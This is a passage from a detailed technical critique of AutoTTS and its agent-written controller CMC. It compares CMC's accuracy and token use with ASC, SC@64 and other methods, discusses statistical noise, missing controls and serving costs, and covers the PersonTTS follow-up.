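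Both settings work against the instruction that a larger β should make the program open branches more readily. They have little effect compared with the higher cap, the larger initial group and the four new branches per round, so β = 1 still uses far more tokens than β = 0.5.

In its comments on the smoothing weight, Claude Code first gave a formula in which the weight rises with β, reasoning that this would slow the response. A few lines later, it added a correction that begins "Actually" and gave a formula in which the weight falls. The code uses the corrected formula, but the introductory comments still describe the weight as rising.

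Mistakes in the comments don't affect the benchmark results, which come from running the code, but they matter to anyone who wants to modify the program. The threshold would have to rise with β to produce the behaviour described in the comment on opening branches. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.04 at β = 1 would shorten the pause after a single finished branch only from 13 rounds to 11, because most of the pause comes from the eight-round window.

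## Checking whether it beats the human-designed methods

CMC's headline token saving of about 70% is relative to SC@64. The saving is only about 35% relative to ASC, which is as accurate as SC@64 and uses about half the tokens. The result also depends heavily on the model. CMC was much more accurate than every human-designed method with Qwen3-1.7B, but with Qwen3-4B, ASC was slightly more accurate than CMC's moderate setting and used slightly fewer tokens.

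### Results on the held-out problems

Each cell of the table gives accuracy and tokens per problem, averaged over the 2025 AIME and HMMT sets.

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC@64 | 23.5%, 914k | 34.3%, 1,094k | 60.1%, 1,128k | 62.8%, 1,196k | 45.2%, 1,083k |
| ASC | 23.5%, 617k | 34.3%, 594k | 60.2%, 333k | 62.8%, 486k | 45.2%, 507k |
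| ESC | 23.5%, 896k | 34.3%, 964k | 60.1%, 892k | 62.8%, 928k | 45.2%, 920k |
| Parallel-Probe | 24.1%, 716k | 33.7%, 818k | 60.4%, 839k | 62.0%, 872k | 45.0%, 811k |
| CMC, β = 0.5 | 21.8%, 254k | 38.6%, 344k | 59.8%, 349k | 61.1%, 379k | 45.3%, 331k |
| CMC, β = 1 | 24.6%, 481k | 40.6%, 646k | 60.5%, 649k | 62.7%, 711k | 47.1%, 622k |

Zheng and colleagues report an average of 23.2% for each of SC@64, ASC and ESC with the smallest model. This report uses 23.5% instead, which is the average of the two benchmark scores, 28.9% and 18.1%. The 23.2% is probably a mistake, because the paper's overall average of 45.2% for SC@64 is correct only with 23.5%.

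The headline result comes from the last column, where CMC at β = 0.5 scores 45.3% and SC@64 scores 45.2%. The reported saving of 69.5% is an average across the four models, with individual savings ranging from 68.3% to 72.2%.

The near-tie in accuracy is an average of quite different results across the four models. Compared with SC@64, CMC at its moderate setting, β = 0.5, gained 4.3 points with Qwen3-1.7B. It lost about 1.7 points with both the smallest and the largest model, and 0.3 with Qwen3-4B. Across those three models, it was 1.3 points less accurate on average but used far fewer tokens.

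At β = 1, CMC had the best accuracy in five of the eight pairings of model and benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Best human-designed method | CMC, β = 0.5 | CMC, β = 1 | Lead at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, AIME | 29.7% (Parallel-Probe) | 28.6% | 31.1% | +1.4 |
| 0.6B, HMMT | 18.5% (Parallel-Probe) | 14.9% | 18.0% | −0.5 |
| 1.7B, AIME | 44.7% (Parallel-Probe) | 46.7% | 49.0% | +4.3 |
| 1.7B, HMMT | 24.2% (SC@64, ASC, ESC) | 30.5% | 32.1% | +7.9 |
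| 4B, AIME | 76.6% (SC@64, ESC) | 73.8% | 74.4% | −2.2 |
| 4B, HMMT | 44.7% (Parallel-Probe) | 45.7% | 46.5% | +1.8 |
| 8B, AIME | 76.9% (Parallel-Probe) | 74.1% | 75.8% | −1.1 |
| 8B, HMMT | 48.9% (SC@64, ESC) | 48.1% | 49.5% | +0.6 |

The five wins vary a lot in size. The 7.9-point lead with Qwen3-1.7B on HMMT equals more than two problems out of 30, and the 0.6-point lead with Qwen3-8B about a fifth of a problem. The figures also support Zheng and colleagues' claim that CMC beats every human-designed method on average with three of the four models, but with Qwen3-4B the margin over Parallel-Probe is only 0.05 points.

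### Compared with ASC

ASC has the same average accuracy as SC@64 and uses 507,000 tokens per problem. CMC at β = 0.5 uses 331,000, which is 35% fewer, or about 31% fewer counting its probe tokens.

CMC at β = 0.5 was more accurate than ASC and used fewer tokens in three of the eight pairings of model and benchmark: both benchmarks with Qwen3-1.7B, and HMMT with Qwen3-4B. ASC was better on both measures on AIME with Qwen3-4B, where it scored 76.4% with 277,000 tokens and CMC scored 73.8% with 332,000. In the other four pairings, CMC used 11% to 62% fewer tokens but was 0.3 to 3.2 percentage points less accurate.

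At β = 1, CMC used 23% more tokens than ASC on average and was 1.9 points more accurate. Most of that gain came from Qwen3-1.7B. With the other three models, CMC was only 0.4 points more accurate and used 28% more tokens. With Qwen3-8B, ASC was slightly more accurate (62.8% against 62.7%) and used 486,000 tokens, compared with 711,000 for CMC.

A setting is on the *accuracy–token frontier* if no other setting is more accurate while using fewer tokens. With Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, only CMC's two settings are on the frontier. With Qwen3-0.6B, β = 1 beat all four human-designed methods on both measures. With Qwen3-4B, β = 0.5 is off the frontier because ASC was more accurate and used fewer tokens. β = 1 is still on it because it scored 0.3 points higher than ASC, though it used almost twice as many tokens. With Qwen3-8B, β = 0.5 is on the frontier because it used the fewest tokens, and β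 = 1 is off it because ASC beat it on both measures.

The Qwen3-4B result depends on which of two published token counts for ASC is right. The AutoTTS paper lists an average of 333,000 tokens, but the earlier Parallel-Probe paper by Zheng, Huang and colleagues lists 406,000, although both papers use the same confidence threshold for ASC. With the older figures, CMC at β = 0.5 would use 14% fewer tokens than ASC on this model, at slightly lower accuracy, and its average saving over ASC across the four models would rise from 35% to 37%.

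ASC also adapts more to the model and the benchmark. Its token saving over SC@64 ranges from 27% with Qwen3-0.6B on the AIME to 75% with Qwen3-4B on the same problems. CMC's saving at β = 0.5 stays between 68% and 73% in all eight held-out pairings and all four on the search set. Such steady averages are to be expected from a program that opens most of its branches on a fixed schedule before any of them finish, though token use could still vary a lot between problems within a benchmark.

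These totals leave out speed, where CMC should have a clear advantage over ASC.

### The published scaling curves

The results so far cover only two values of β. Zheng and colleagues also plot accuracy against tokens over a range of budgets, varying β for CMC and the maximum number of branches for the human-designed methods. They say CMC's curve lies above the others in all four charts, which would mean it is more accurate at any given number of tokens. In the caption, they more cautiously call the curves for medium-to-large models "competitive and often stronger". The Decoder describes CMC's curve as level with or above the rest.

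According to the project page from Zheng and colleagues, the charts, one for each model, show AIME for the two smaller models and HMMT for the two larger ones. CMC at β = 1 had the best accuracy in all four of these pairings. The charts leave out the other four pairings, and β = 1 was best in only one of those. There are 16 ways to pick one benchmark for each model, and β = 1 has the best accuracy throughout in only two of them.

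The missing charts would look quite different. On the AIME with Qwen3-4B, ASC was more accurate than both settings of CMC and used fewer tokens than either. With Qwen3-8B, ASC was again more accurate than both, and only the β = 0.5 setting used fewer tokens than ASC. The curves are good evidence that CMC can improve the frontier in some settings, but the results table shows that it doesn't do so in general.

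The curves may also disadvantage ASC because they vary its cap on branches but not its confidence threshold. Lowering the cap mostly affects hard questions, since ASC stops after a few branches on easy ones anyway. The threshold affects both. At a threshold of 0.90, ASC would stop after three unanimous answers instead of four, using about a quarter fewer tokens on the easiest questions. CMC's threshold is 0.91 at β = 0.5 and falls further at lower β, so a fair comparison would let ASC's threshold vary too.

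### How much 60 problems can show

One problem is worth 3.3 points on a 30-problem benchmark and 1.7 points on the average of two such benchmarks. Most accuracy differences between these methods amount to less than one problem. A difference can be a fraction of a problem because each score is an average over 64 simulated runs, and a controller may solve a problem in only some of them.

Averaging over runs removes one kind of noise and leaves another. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two:

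total variance = prediction variance + data variance.

Prediction variance arises because a model gives different answers to the same question. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of a training method, notes that two single runs on the same AIME can differ by as much as 15 points. The 64 runs in AutoTTS greatly reduce this variance but cannot remove it, because they share a pool of 128 branches.

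Data variance comes from the choice of questions. A different set of 30 equally good problems would suit some methods more and others less. Drawing the branches again doesn't reduce it, because the problems stay the same. Testing four models on the same 60 problems doesn't help much either, since a problem that happens to suit CMC may suit it with several models.

Wang gives a rule of thumb for comparing two systems on the same *N* questions, with one answer to each. If the accuracy is *p*, the standard error of the difference is about

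√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*).

For an accuracy of 45% on 60 problems, the standard error is 6.4 points. Averaging over many answers lowers it. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it falls from 4 points to between 1 and 2, which would be 1.7 to 3.3 points with 60 problems. The true figure for CMC could be lower, because two controllers that vote on the same model's branches probably agree more often than two different models do.

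By this estimate, CMC's losses of 0.3 to 1.7 points at β = 0.5 are within the noise, so CMC may be slightly worse than SC@64 with those three models or equally good. The gains with Qwen3-1.7B, 4.3 points at β = 0.5 and 6.3 at β = 1, are large enough to take seriously but not conclusive.

The strength of the evidence for these gains depends on how they are spread across the problems. The gain at β = 1 is about four problems out of 60. Suppose CMC reliably solves five problems that SC@64 misses and misses one that SC@64 solves. If each of the six were equally likely to favour either method, a split at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time. Now suppose instead that CMC raises the chance of success by 20 points on each of 20 problems. The total gain is again four problems, but the standard error is only 1.2 points, so luck would be very unlikely to explain it. The published averages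 fit both cases, and results for each problem would show which is closer to the truth.

Five wins out of eight is also weaker evidence than it may seem. SC@64, ASC and ESC have almost identical accuracy, so CMC effectively has two rivals, that group and Parallel-Probe. If all three were equally good and the winner of each pairing were random, CMC would come first in at least five of the eight about 9% of the time. The true chance may be higher, because this calculation treats the pairings as independent even though each benchmark appears in four of them.

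The token savings over SC@64 are much more certain than any of the differences in accuracy. They are about the same size for every model and benchmark, and far too large to come from the choice of test problems.

### Controls that the comparison lacks

The most basic missing control is self-consistency with fewer branches. The published charts have no curve for plain self-consistency. In each of the eight pairings, CMC at β = 0.5 uses as many tokens as 18 to 21 complete branches, so a vote over 20 branches would use about the same number without requiring a search for a new algorithm. *One Symptom, Three Levers* lists a comparison at equal compute among the basic requirements for a rigorous evaluation of small models.

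A vote over 20 branches might well score close to SC@64. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 25% of the time, and a different answer each remaining time. The right answer wins about 93% of votes over 64 samples, but only about 80% of votes over 20. If the two percentages are swapped, it wins about 7% of the larger votes and 20% of the smaller ones. The smaller vote therefore loses 13 points on the first kind of problem and gains 13 on the second, so how much a benchmark score drops depends on the balance between the two.

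In the earlier paper, Zheng, Huang and colleagues plotted plain self-consistency at smaller budgets for the two smaller models on the AIME, and found Parallel-Probe more accurate at the same budget. The stored branches contain enough data to plot the same self-consistency curve beside CMC's.

Another missing control is a vote among the first branches to finish. CMC opens many branches, counts only finished answers and usually stops before most branches are done, so its result may come more from favoring branches that finish early than from its rules about confidence. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) tested this simpler method, called short-*m*@*k*. It starts *k* branches together, stops the rest once *m* have finished, and takes a majority vote among those *m*. Ties go to the answer from the shortest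 branch.

With *m* = 3, their method was more accurate than ordinary majority voting at every compute budget they tested on competition mathematics, including with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. With *m* = 1, it beat majority voting at low budgets but usually did worse at high ones. They used at most ten branches, so the results may not carry over to 64.

This method could easily match CMC's budget. With the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the shortest of 20 branches was 41% to 52% shorter than a typical one. If a run stops when the first three of 40 branches finish, and they finish at about half the typical length, it uses about as many tokens as 20 complete branches, which is close to CMC's budget at β = 0.5. If this simple rule were as accurate as CMC, there would be little reason to use CMC, which has twelve internal settings.

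It would also help to compare CMC with simplified versions of itself. The ablations by Zheng and colleagues removed parts of the search, not of the program it produced, so nobody can tell from their results whether the gain with Qwen3-1.7B comes from the extra steps for agreeing branches, from dropping branches, or just from counting early finishers.

### A possible reason for the gain with Qwen3-1.7B

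CMC may gain accuracy by giving extra influence to short branches. This helps if short branches are right more often than long ones.

There is good evidence that they often are. Hassid and colleagues sampled 20 chains for each question and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of 30 competition problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

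| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.8% | 41.7% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 55.6% | 47.5% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (670B) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

These comparisons are within each question. Hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so comparing across questions would make long chains look bad even if length made no difference to the answer. Hassid and colleagues also found that wrong chains contained more words that signal backtracking, such as "wait" and "alternatively", so a long chain may be one in which the model kept abandoning its approach. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) says that the cause is still debated and that long answers can be correct. Its method keeps every vote but gives each one a weight based on its length.

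The tendency for shorter responses to be right more often has limits. *OpenThoughts* (2025) also found that the shortest response was right more often than the longest, but a majority vote was generally better than either on the 2024 AIME. Hassid and colleagues found that correct reasoning chains were no shorter than incorrect ones on the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond questions.

The other methods' results fit the conjecture. CMC is the only one of the five methods that gives short branches extra influence, and with Qwen3-1.7B it gained 2.3 to 7.9 points over SC@64 on the two benchmarks. None of the others gained more than 0.3 points on either benchmark.

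*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) trained this same model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a reward for shorter reasoning. Accuracy improved on questions the model had previously solved between a quarter and half of the time, barely changed on the hardest questions, and fell slightly on the easiest. A reward for longer reasoning had no reliable benefit. Training a model to write less is different from choosing its shorter answers, but both results would make sense if Qwen3-1.7B often reasons for longer than is useful.

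The conjecture doesn't explain why the larger models gained so little. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's wrong answers also tend to have longer reasoning, on three mathematics benchmarks including the 2025 AIME. Yet on that exam, CMC scored below SC@64 with Qwen3-8B at both settings. The paper pools all the questions in each benchmark, so the pattern may come partly from hard questions rather than long chains. It's also possible that favouring short branches helps only when the right answer is a large minority, which may be more common with a middling model. Qwen3-1.7B is an awkward case too, because on the 2024 AIME CMC scored 2.1 to 4.0 points below SC@64, which already scored 72.5%.

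One could test the conjecture directly on the stored branches. If it is right, Qwen3-1.7B's correct branches should be shorter than its wrong ones on the same problem, and the difference should matter more on the two 2025 benchmarks than on the 2024 AIME.

### Another model family and another subject

All the results so far come from Qwen3 models on competition mathematics. *One Symptom, Three Levers* also requires replication outside the Qwen family, and notes that even a random training signal can raise a Qwen model's score. AutoTTS involves no training, but that result is still a good reason not to generalise from one model family.

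Zheng and colleagues ran two transfer tests with the same program. The first used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the 2025 HMMT, and the second used Qwen3-1.7B on GPQA-Diamond. Neither test included Parallel-Probe.

| Method | Llama-based model, HMMT | Qwen3-1.7B, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| SC@64 | 26.7%, 986k | 41.3%, 510k |
| ASC | 26.5%, 583k | 41.0%, 186k |
| ESC | 26.7%, 952k | 41.3%, 392k |
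| CMC, β = 0.5 | 26.3%, 279k | 41.6%, 151k |
| CMC, β = 1 | 27.2%, 534k | 41.6%, 270k |

With the Llama-based model, CMC with β = 1 was the most accurate method and used 8% fewer tokens than ASC. The moderate setting used 52% fewer tokens than ASC and was 0.2 points less accurate, a difference of less than a tenth of a problem. CMC therefore did at least as well here as with most of the Qwen3 models, though without the large accuracy gain seen with Qwen3-1.7B.

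On GPQA-Diamond, β = 0.5 was 0.6 points more accurate than ASC and used 19% fewer tokens. The saving would still be about 14% after counting the tokens used by probes. β = 1 used 79% more tokens than β = 0.5 and was no more accurate.

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, more than the two held-out mathematics sets combined, but a difference of 0.6 points is still only about one question, so the accuracy of all five entries is effectively the same. The test also used the model with which CMC had done best, so it can't show how CMC would compare with ASC on science questions with Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B. Those models' answers agree soonest, and ASC had its best mathematics results with them.

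## Using the controller and the search under other requirements

Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy and total tokens, but not running time or cost. Someone who runs a model as a service may care more about how long an answer takes or how much hardware it uses, and a controller that saves tokens can do badly on both. A follow-up study from October 2026 reran the search with those requirements built in, and the resulting programs met users' requirements far more often than CMC did.

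### Tokens and waiting time

For every token a model writes, the processor reads the model's parameters from memory. With only a few branches running, this reading takes most of the time, so the processor can advance several branches almost as quickly as one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with a 32-billion-parameter model in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*. Going from one branch to 16 added almost no time, and 64 branches took only slightly longer. To reach similar accuracy, a single long chain used about a ninth as many tokens as parallel voting but took 1.6 times as long.

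Working in sequence can still save time if there are few steps. *CoRefine* (2026) describes a method that revises an answer an average of 2.7 times. On the 2024 AIME, the method took 12% less time than a vote over 20 answers and scored 90.0%, compared with 90.6% for the vote.

CMC should be much faster than ASC, which completes each branch before it starts the next. But it may be slower than SC@64 on hard questions, because it opens its branches gradually. At β = 0.5, the last branches start about 18 rounds after the first. If the answers keep disagreeing and a branch needs 30 intervals, a run can last about 48 rounds, or 24,000 tokens in sequence, compared with 15,000 for SC@64.

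Branches also have to wait for one another within a round. At β = 0.5, a branch that agrees with the leading answer writes 1,000 tokens per round, while one that disagrees writes 500 and then waits. The published code extends one branch at a time. This makes no difference in replay but would be even slower live, so a live version has to run all the extensions in a round in parallel.

Waiting between stages can cancel out the time saved by generating fewer tokens. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang et al., 2026) tested DeepConf with an 8-billion-parameter model on HMMT problems. DeepConf completes 16 branches before it starts the other 48, and the two stages spent 680 and 726 seconds generating text, or 1,406 in total. A 64-way vote generated almost twice as many tokens in 1,256 seconds.

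### Memory and other users

The vote still took longer overall because it waited another 1,526 seconds for memory, while DeepConf waited only 263. As a model writes a branch, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache. When the processor's memory fills up, the software pauses some branches until others finish, then rebuilds the paused branches' caches.

CMC should also spend less time waiting for memory than SC@64. Qwen3-8B stores about 147 kilobytes per token in the usual 16-bit format, so a branch of 15,000 tokens needs 2.2 gigabytes. Sixty-four such branches need about 140 gigabytes, more than the 96 on the processor that Liang and colleagues used. The 34 branches that CMC can open at β = 0.5 need at most 75 gigabytes, and less in practice because they start at different times.

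Even so, token savings don't guarantee a faster answer. DeepConf used fewer tokens than voting in all 15 pairings of model and benchmark that Liang and colleagues tested, but it took longer in six of them. All six were on benchmarks outside competition mathematics, and DeepConf was faster than voting with all three models on AIME and HMMT. With Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GPQA-Diamond, DeepConf used 47% fewer tokens than voting but took 19% longer. Liang and colleagues' method, STEP, drops the least promising branch whenever memory fills up. On that same test, STEP used 10% more tokens than DeepConf but finished in about a third of the time.

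These tests ran on hardware that was handling no other work. A busy service advances many users' requests together, one token per step, so each extra branch lengthens the step for everyone. *Pacing Branch Parallelism in LLM Serving* (Gandhi, Hari and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Qwen3-32B. When the server ran every available branch immediately, it met its latency targets less than half the time. The paper's scheduler, PACE, adds a branch only if the predicted delay is acceptable for the most urgent request, and it met the targets 99% of the time.

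Their workloads averaged only three to five branches at a time, while CMC opens up to 34 or 64. A paused branch in PACE also ties up little memory, because the branches share most of their text and therefore most of their cache. CMC's branches share only the question, so a paused branch keeps gigabytes of memory that other requests could use. The low overhead of extra branches that Wang, Zhang and colleagues found therefore benefits one person with a lightly loaded machine much more than a busy service.

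### The price of probes

On a private server, probes add little time. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) tested a stopping rule for single chains with Qwen3-8B. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the rule probed each question about ten times and cut the average response time by 20%, in proportion to the tokens it saved. With the cache off, the model had to reread its reasoning at every probe, but the time per token was only 4% higher than without early stopping.

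Probing costs much more when a provider charges for text that the user sends again. Dong and colleagues priced that text at 2.5% and 25% of the rate for generated tokens. At those prices, their rule, which probes frequently, often cost as much as letting the model finish, and stopping the model at a fixed length on every question was cheaper.

The same calculation gives a worse result for CMC. At β = 0.5, it uses 331,000 tokens per problem, or about 20 intervals for each of 34 branches. Probing a branch after every interval and then resuming it requires sending about 200,000 tokens of earlier text per branch. At the lower price, this raises the total to the equivalent of about 500,000 generated tokens, which eliminates the saving over ASC. At the higher price, the total is about two million, nearly twice the cost of SC@64.

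Research on test-time scaling has been slow to count such costs. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) noted in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* that earlier work on allocating computation had largely ignored latency. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey from November, still compares methods by generated tokens and assumes perfect cache reuse. It reasonably justifies this by noting that running time depends on hardware, batching and scheduling, so a figure from one server may not apply to another.

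### Searching for one user's requirements

Wang, Liu and colleagues put time and cost into the search itself. Tong Zheng is the only person who worked on both this project and AutoTTS. In their system, PersonTTS, a user sets three limits:

- a minimum accuracy over a set of problems;
- a maximum time for the slowest problem in the set;
- a maximum average cost per problem.

Cost is the number of tokens weighted by model size, so a token from a 32-billion-parameter model counts four times as much as one from Qwen3-8B. Each of the 1,000 replay runs covers the whole problem set, and the score is the share of runs that meet all three limits. For example, if a user allows ten minutes per problem, a run that solves 29 of 30 problems but takes 11 minutes on one problem counts as a failure.

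The controller has more options than in AutoTTS. For each new branch, it can choose among the six Qwen3 models in the stored pool, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It can also send a finished branch back for self-refinement, and open or extend a group of branches at once. It can read the user's three limits and adapt to them, for example by choosing a smaller model when the spending limit is low.

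Wang, Liu and colleagues simulated the users. They first ran 1,260 fixed configurations with different models, numbers of branches, depths and amounts of refinement. They then drew the users' limits from the range of results and selected users to cover both easy and hard requirements. For each benchmark, they created 100 users for building up experience and 20 for testing.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the controllers in five rounds per user. It could read earlier programs, traces and the share of runs that met each limit, but it could edit only one file and could not run or score its own code. This was stricter than AutoTTS, where Claude Code could run accuracy tests in a sandbox.

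PersonTTS can also reuse work from earlier searches in two ways. A *warm start* gives the agent the program found for the earlier user with the most similar limits. The *Guide* is a document that an agent wrote based on earlier searches, with advice on which changes tended to help and how to diagnose failures.

### Results for new users

The table gives the scores for the 20 test users on problems that the search did not use. The last two columns give the agent's average cost and time per user, with AIME first and HMMT second.

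| Method | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | Search cost | Search time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASC | 0.0% | 5.0% | | |
| ESC | 0.0% | 5.0% | | |
| Parallel-Probe with refinement | 9.4% | 11.5% | | |
| AutoTTS, β = 0.5 | 16.0% | 3.2% | | |
| AutoTTS, β = 1 | 35.5% | 0.15% | | |
| PersonTTS, no reuse | 79.2% | 69.2% | $10.30, $12.34 | 75, 85 |
| PersonTTS, warm start only | 79.6% | 74.0% | $10.64, $12.76 | 66, 76 |
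| PersonTTS, Guide only | 83.5% | 79.1% | $6.64, $7.87 | 40, 46 |
| PersonTTS, full method | 83.9% | 77.3% | $7.40, $8.84 | 40, 49 |

Most of the improvement comes from searching for each user separately. Without help from earlier users, this search more than doubled the best older score on AIME and reached six times the best older score on HMMT. Reusing work from earlier users added five to eight points and cut the agent's cost by nearly 30%.

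The Guide seems to account for most of that benefit. With the Guide alone, PersonTTS did slightly better on HMMT than the full method, was within half a point of it on AIME, and cost less on both. The warm start may even have hurt on HMMT. When Wang, Liu and colleagues limited the collection of earlier programs to 20 users instead of 100, the score on the search problems fell from 90.9% to 86.2%, but the held-out score rose from 77.3% to 86.1%. On AIME, the larger collection raised both scores. A larger collection makes it easier to find a program that happens to suit the search problems, and the HMMT search used only 30.

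Even without any reuse, scores dropped on new problems. The fresh search scored 87.0% on its HMMT search problems and 69.2% on the held-out ones. On AIME, where it had 60 search problems, the score fell less, from 85.6% to 79.2%.

### Why the comparison is hard on AutoTTS

AutoTTS searched for a good balance between accuracy and tokens. Its controller has no access to the user's limits or to elapsed time. It also can't choose a model or ask for a revision, although the limits came from configurations that used all six models and up to five rounds of refinement. If a user wants accuracy that only the 32-billion-parameter model can reach, no value of β will produce it with a smaller model. A good stopping rule for a large model also doesn't help a user whose limits allow only the smallest one.

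Wang, Liu and colleagues also reported β = 0.5 and β = 1 in separate rows, so each value applied to all 20 users. It would be more sensible to choose β for each user. The two settings behave so differently on the two benchmarks that this choice could matter a lot, though it probably wouldn't close a gap of more than 40 points.

The comparison also leaves out a simpler method, which is to pick the best of the 1,260 fixed configurations for each user. This would not need a coding agent, because the configurations already had replay results on the search problems. Such a simple rule might do well. In tests by Dong and colleagues, a fixed limit on reasoning length saved 20.5% of tokens on average, nearly as much as their learned stopping rule (22.7%). If a fixed configuration did nearly as well as PersonTTS, the advantage of PersonTTS over AutoTTS would come mostly from choosing the right model,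 not from the programs that Claude wrote.

The scores are therefore weak evidence that CMC is a bad controller for its original purpose, but they do give good reason not to expect a controller built for one purpose to serve another.

### Rerunning the search instead of copying the program

Wang, Liu and colleagues found the same in another test, this time with their own programs. For each test user, they took the program of a user with similar limits on the other benchmark and ran it unchanged. Programs from AIME scored 25.1% on HMMT 2025, and programs from HMMT scored 43.0% on AIME 2026. After a new search, the scores were 77.3% and 83.9%. The transferred programs still beat every older method in the table. The test changed both the user and the problems, so it is unclear which change lowered the scores more.

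Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern with much simpler rules. They tuned each rule so that stopping early would lose at most 5% of all questions. A question counts as lost if the model would have got it right by finishing. When they moved the rules to another benchmark, 18 of 44 exceeded the limit, and the worst lost about half of all questions. The failures came mostly from moving rules tuned on short reasoning to problems that need long reasoning. Retuning on the new benchmark brought all 44 within the limit.

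CMC held up reasonably well on another model family and another subject, but the goal was the same in those tests. For someone with a different goal, the AutoTTS procedure is more useful than CMC. They would store branches for their own questions, write down their actual requirements, and have an agent search again.

Running the search is worthwhile only for someone with a fair number of questions to answer. Storing 128 branches for each of 30 problems takes about 58 million tokens for one model. If CMC's average savings carried over, someone who now uses SC@64 would save that many tokens after about 80 questions, and someone who uses ASC would do so after about 330. The agent's fee is extra, and the search requires questions with known answers.

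Thirty problems are also too few for a firm guarantee. Dong and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 59 test questions to show with 95% confidence that a rule loses at most 5% of questions, even if the rule loses none of those tested. A user with a strict time limit would have to test the chosen program on a live server, because replay only estimates running time.

### Replications and extensions

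No independent replication of AutoTTS appears to have been published by early December 2026. PersonTTS comes closest, since it ran the AutoTTS controller on newly generated branches, but it shares an author with AutoTTS and measured something else. Dream-RSI, a later paper with Tong Zheng as first author, isn't independent either.

Zheng and colleagues promise to release their data and code. The program printed in their paper is enough to rebuild CMC, but reproducing the exact figures would require the stored branches. Wang, Liu and colleagues say they have released their code and data, so their project may be easier to build on.

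Both searches relied on Anthropic's models, and neither seems to have a published test with an open-source agent. ATLAS, in which a language model takes the place of the controller, offers some indirect evidence. Qin and colleagues tried open-weight models in this role while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions. On HLE-Verified, a set of very hard expert questions, Qwen3.6-35B raised accuracy from 48% to 56%, the same as when Sonnet filled both roles. On programming problems, Qwen raised accuracy by only about one point, against five for Sonnet. These results are weak evidence of how an open model would do in the AutoTTS search, because managing a handful of solutions is a different job from writing several hundred lines of working code.

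Nobody seems to have extended the method to tree search or to agents that use tools. Tool use would break the assumption that makes replay valid, because branches that share a live system can interfere with one another. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one branch deleting a record that another is about to read. In the paper's solution, a second agent predicts the result of each action, using only read-only tools on the real system. Stored branches could still work if every branch had its own copy of the system, but many company systems are too large or too sensitive to copy.

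Choosing among finished attempts is also harder in software than in mathematics. Two correct repairs to a program rarely match word for word, so a controller can't count votes as CMC does. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *LatentSift* that one software agent used about 850,000 tokens to generate 16 attempts at a task and another 1,050,000 to choose among them. Their filter uses the model's internal states to discard half the attempts early, which reduced the tokens spent on choosing by 62% with a slightly higher success rate. A version of AutoTTS for software agents would need a signal like this in place of matching answers, and its formula for token use would have to include the tokens spent on choosing.

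## How much of the research the agent did

Claude Code worked out why earlier controllers had failed and wrote the new ones. People did almost everything else, from choosing the problem to testing the result. Zheng and colleagues intended this split. They also put many hints about good strategies into the environment, so it is hard to say how much of the final program was the agent's own idea.

### The division of labour

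| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem, the five actions and the cost measure | People |
| Generating and storing the branches | People, using the Qwen3 models |
| Supplying earlier methods with their code, results and traces | People |
| Setting the rules, including the single knob β | People |
| Diagnosing why earlier controllers failed | Claude Code |
| Writing each controller and the schedule that β controls | Claude Code |
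| Choosing the final controller | People, by a rule fixed in advance |
| Testing it on held-out problems | People |
| Explaining how it works | People, apparently drawing on Claude Code's comments |

The paper's explanation of the final program, CMC, is close to the comments in the code. Claude Code described the rule for opening branches as "a feedback loop not present in prior proposals", and Zheng and colleagues call it "a closed feedback loop absent in all hand-crafted baselines". They also repeat Claude Code's inaccurate statement that the program won't stop while confidence is falling.

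Some of the program's ideas were in the prompt. To explain the rule about β, Zheng and colleagues list settings that a controller might have, including a warm-up, a pruning patience, a stability window, a confidence threshold and a "per-step probe burst". Five of CMC's twelve settings correspond roughly to these. Four of the five also resemble settings in the human-designed methods that the agent received. The exception is the burst, which in CMC is the number of intervals an agreeing branch advances in one round. Zheng and colleagues may have taken the idea of a burst from controllers that agents wrote in their preliminary experiments, in which case an agent thought of it first.

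### Could people have designed it?

Zheng and colleagues think CMC's combination of rules is hard to reach by intuition alone. The table compares each of CMC's four mechanisms with what the agent already had or people had published.

| Mechanism | Instruction in the prompt | Closest human precedent | What the agent added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when confidence is high and steady | Be reluctant to stop on a new consensus | ASC's confidence formula | A smoothed confidence value and a check on its trend |
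| Open branches when confidence stalls | Decide adaptively when to open branches | The Parallel-Probe paper's advice to adjust width and depth together | The trend in confidence as the trigger |
| Give agreeing branches extra steps | Adapt depth as well as width | Parallel-Probe's comparison of each branch with the majority | More steps as the response to agreement |
| Drop branches after long disagreement | Avoid aggressive early pruning | Parallel-Probe's pruning rule | Comparison with finished answers, and a minimum of two running branches |

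Zheng, Huang and colleagues had already argued in February 2026 that a controller should widen or deepen its search depending on how hard the question is. Their own method only partly does this, because it always starts with 64 branches. CMC goes further by opening branches during the run.

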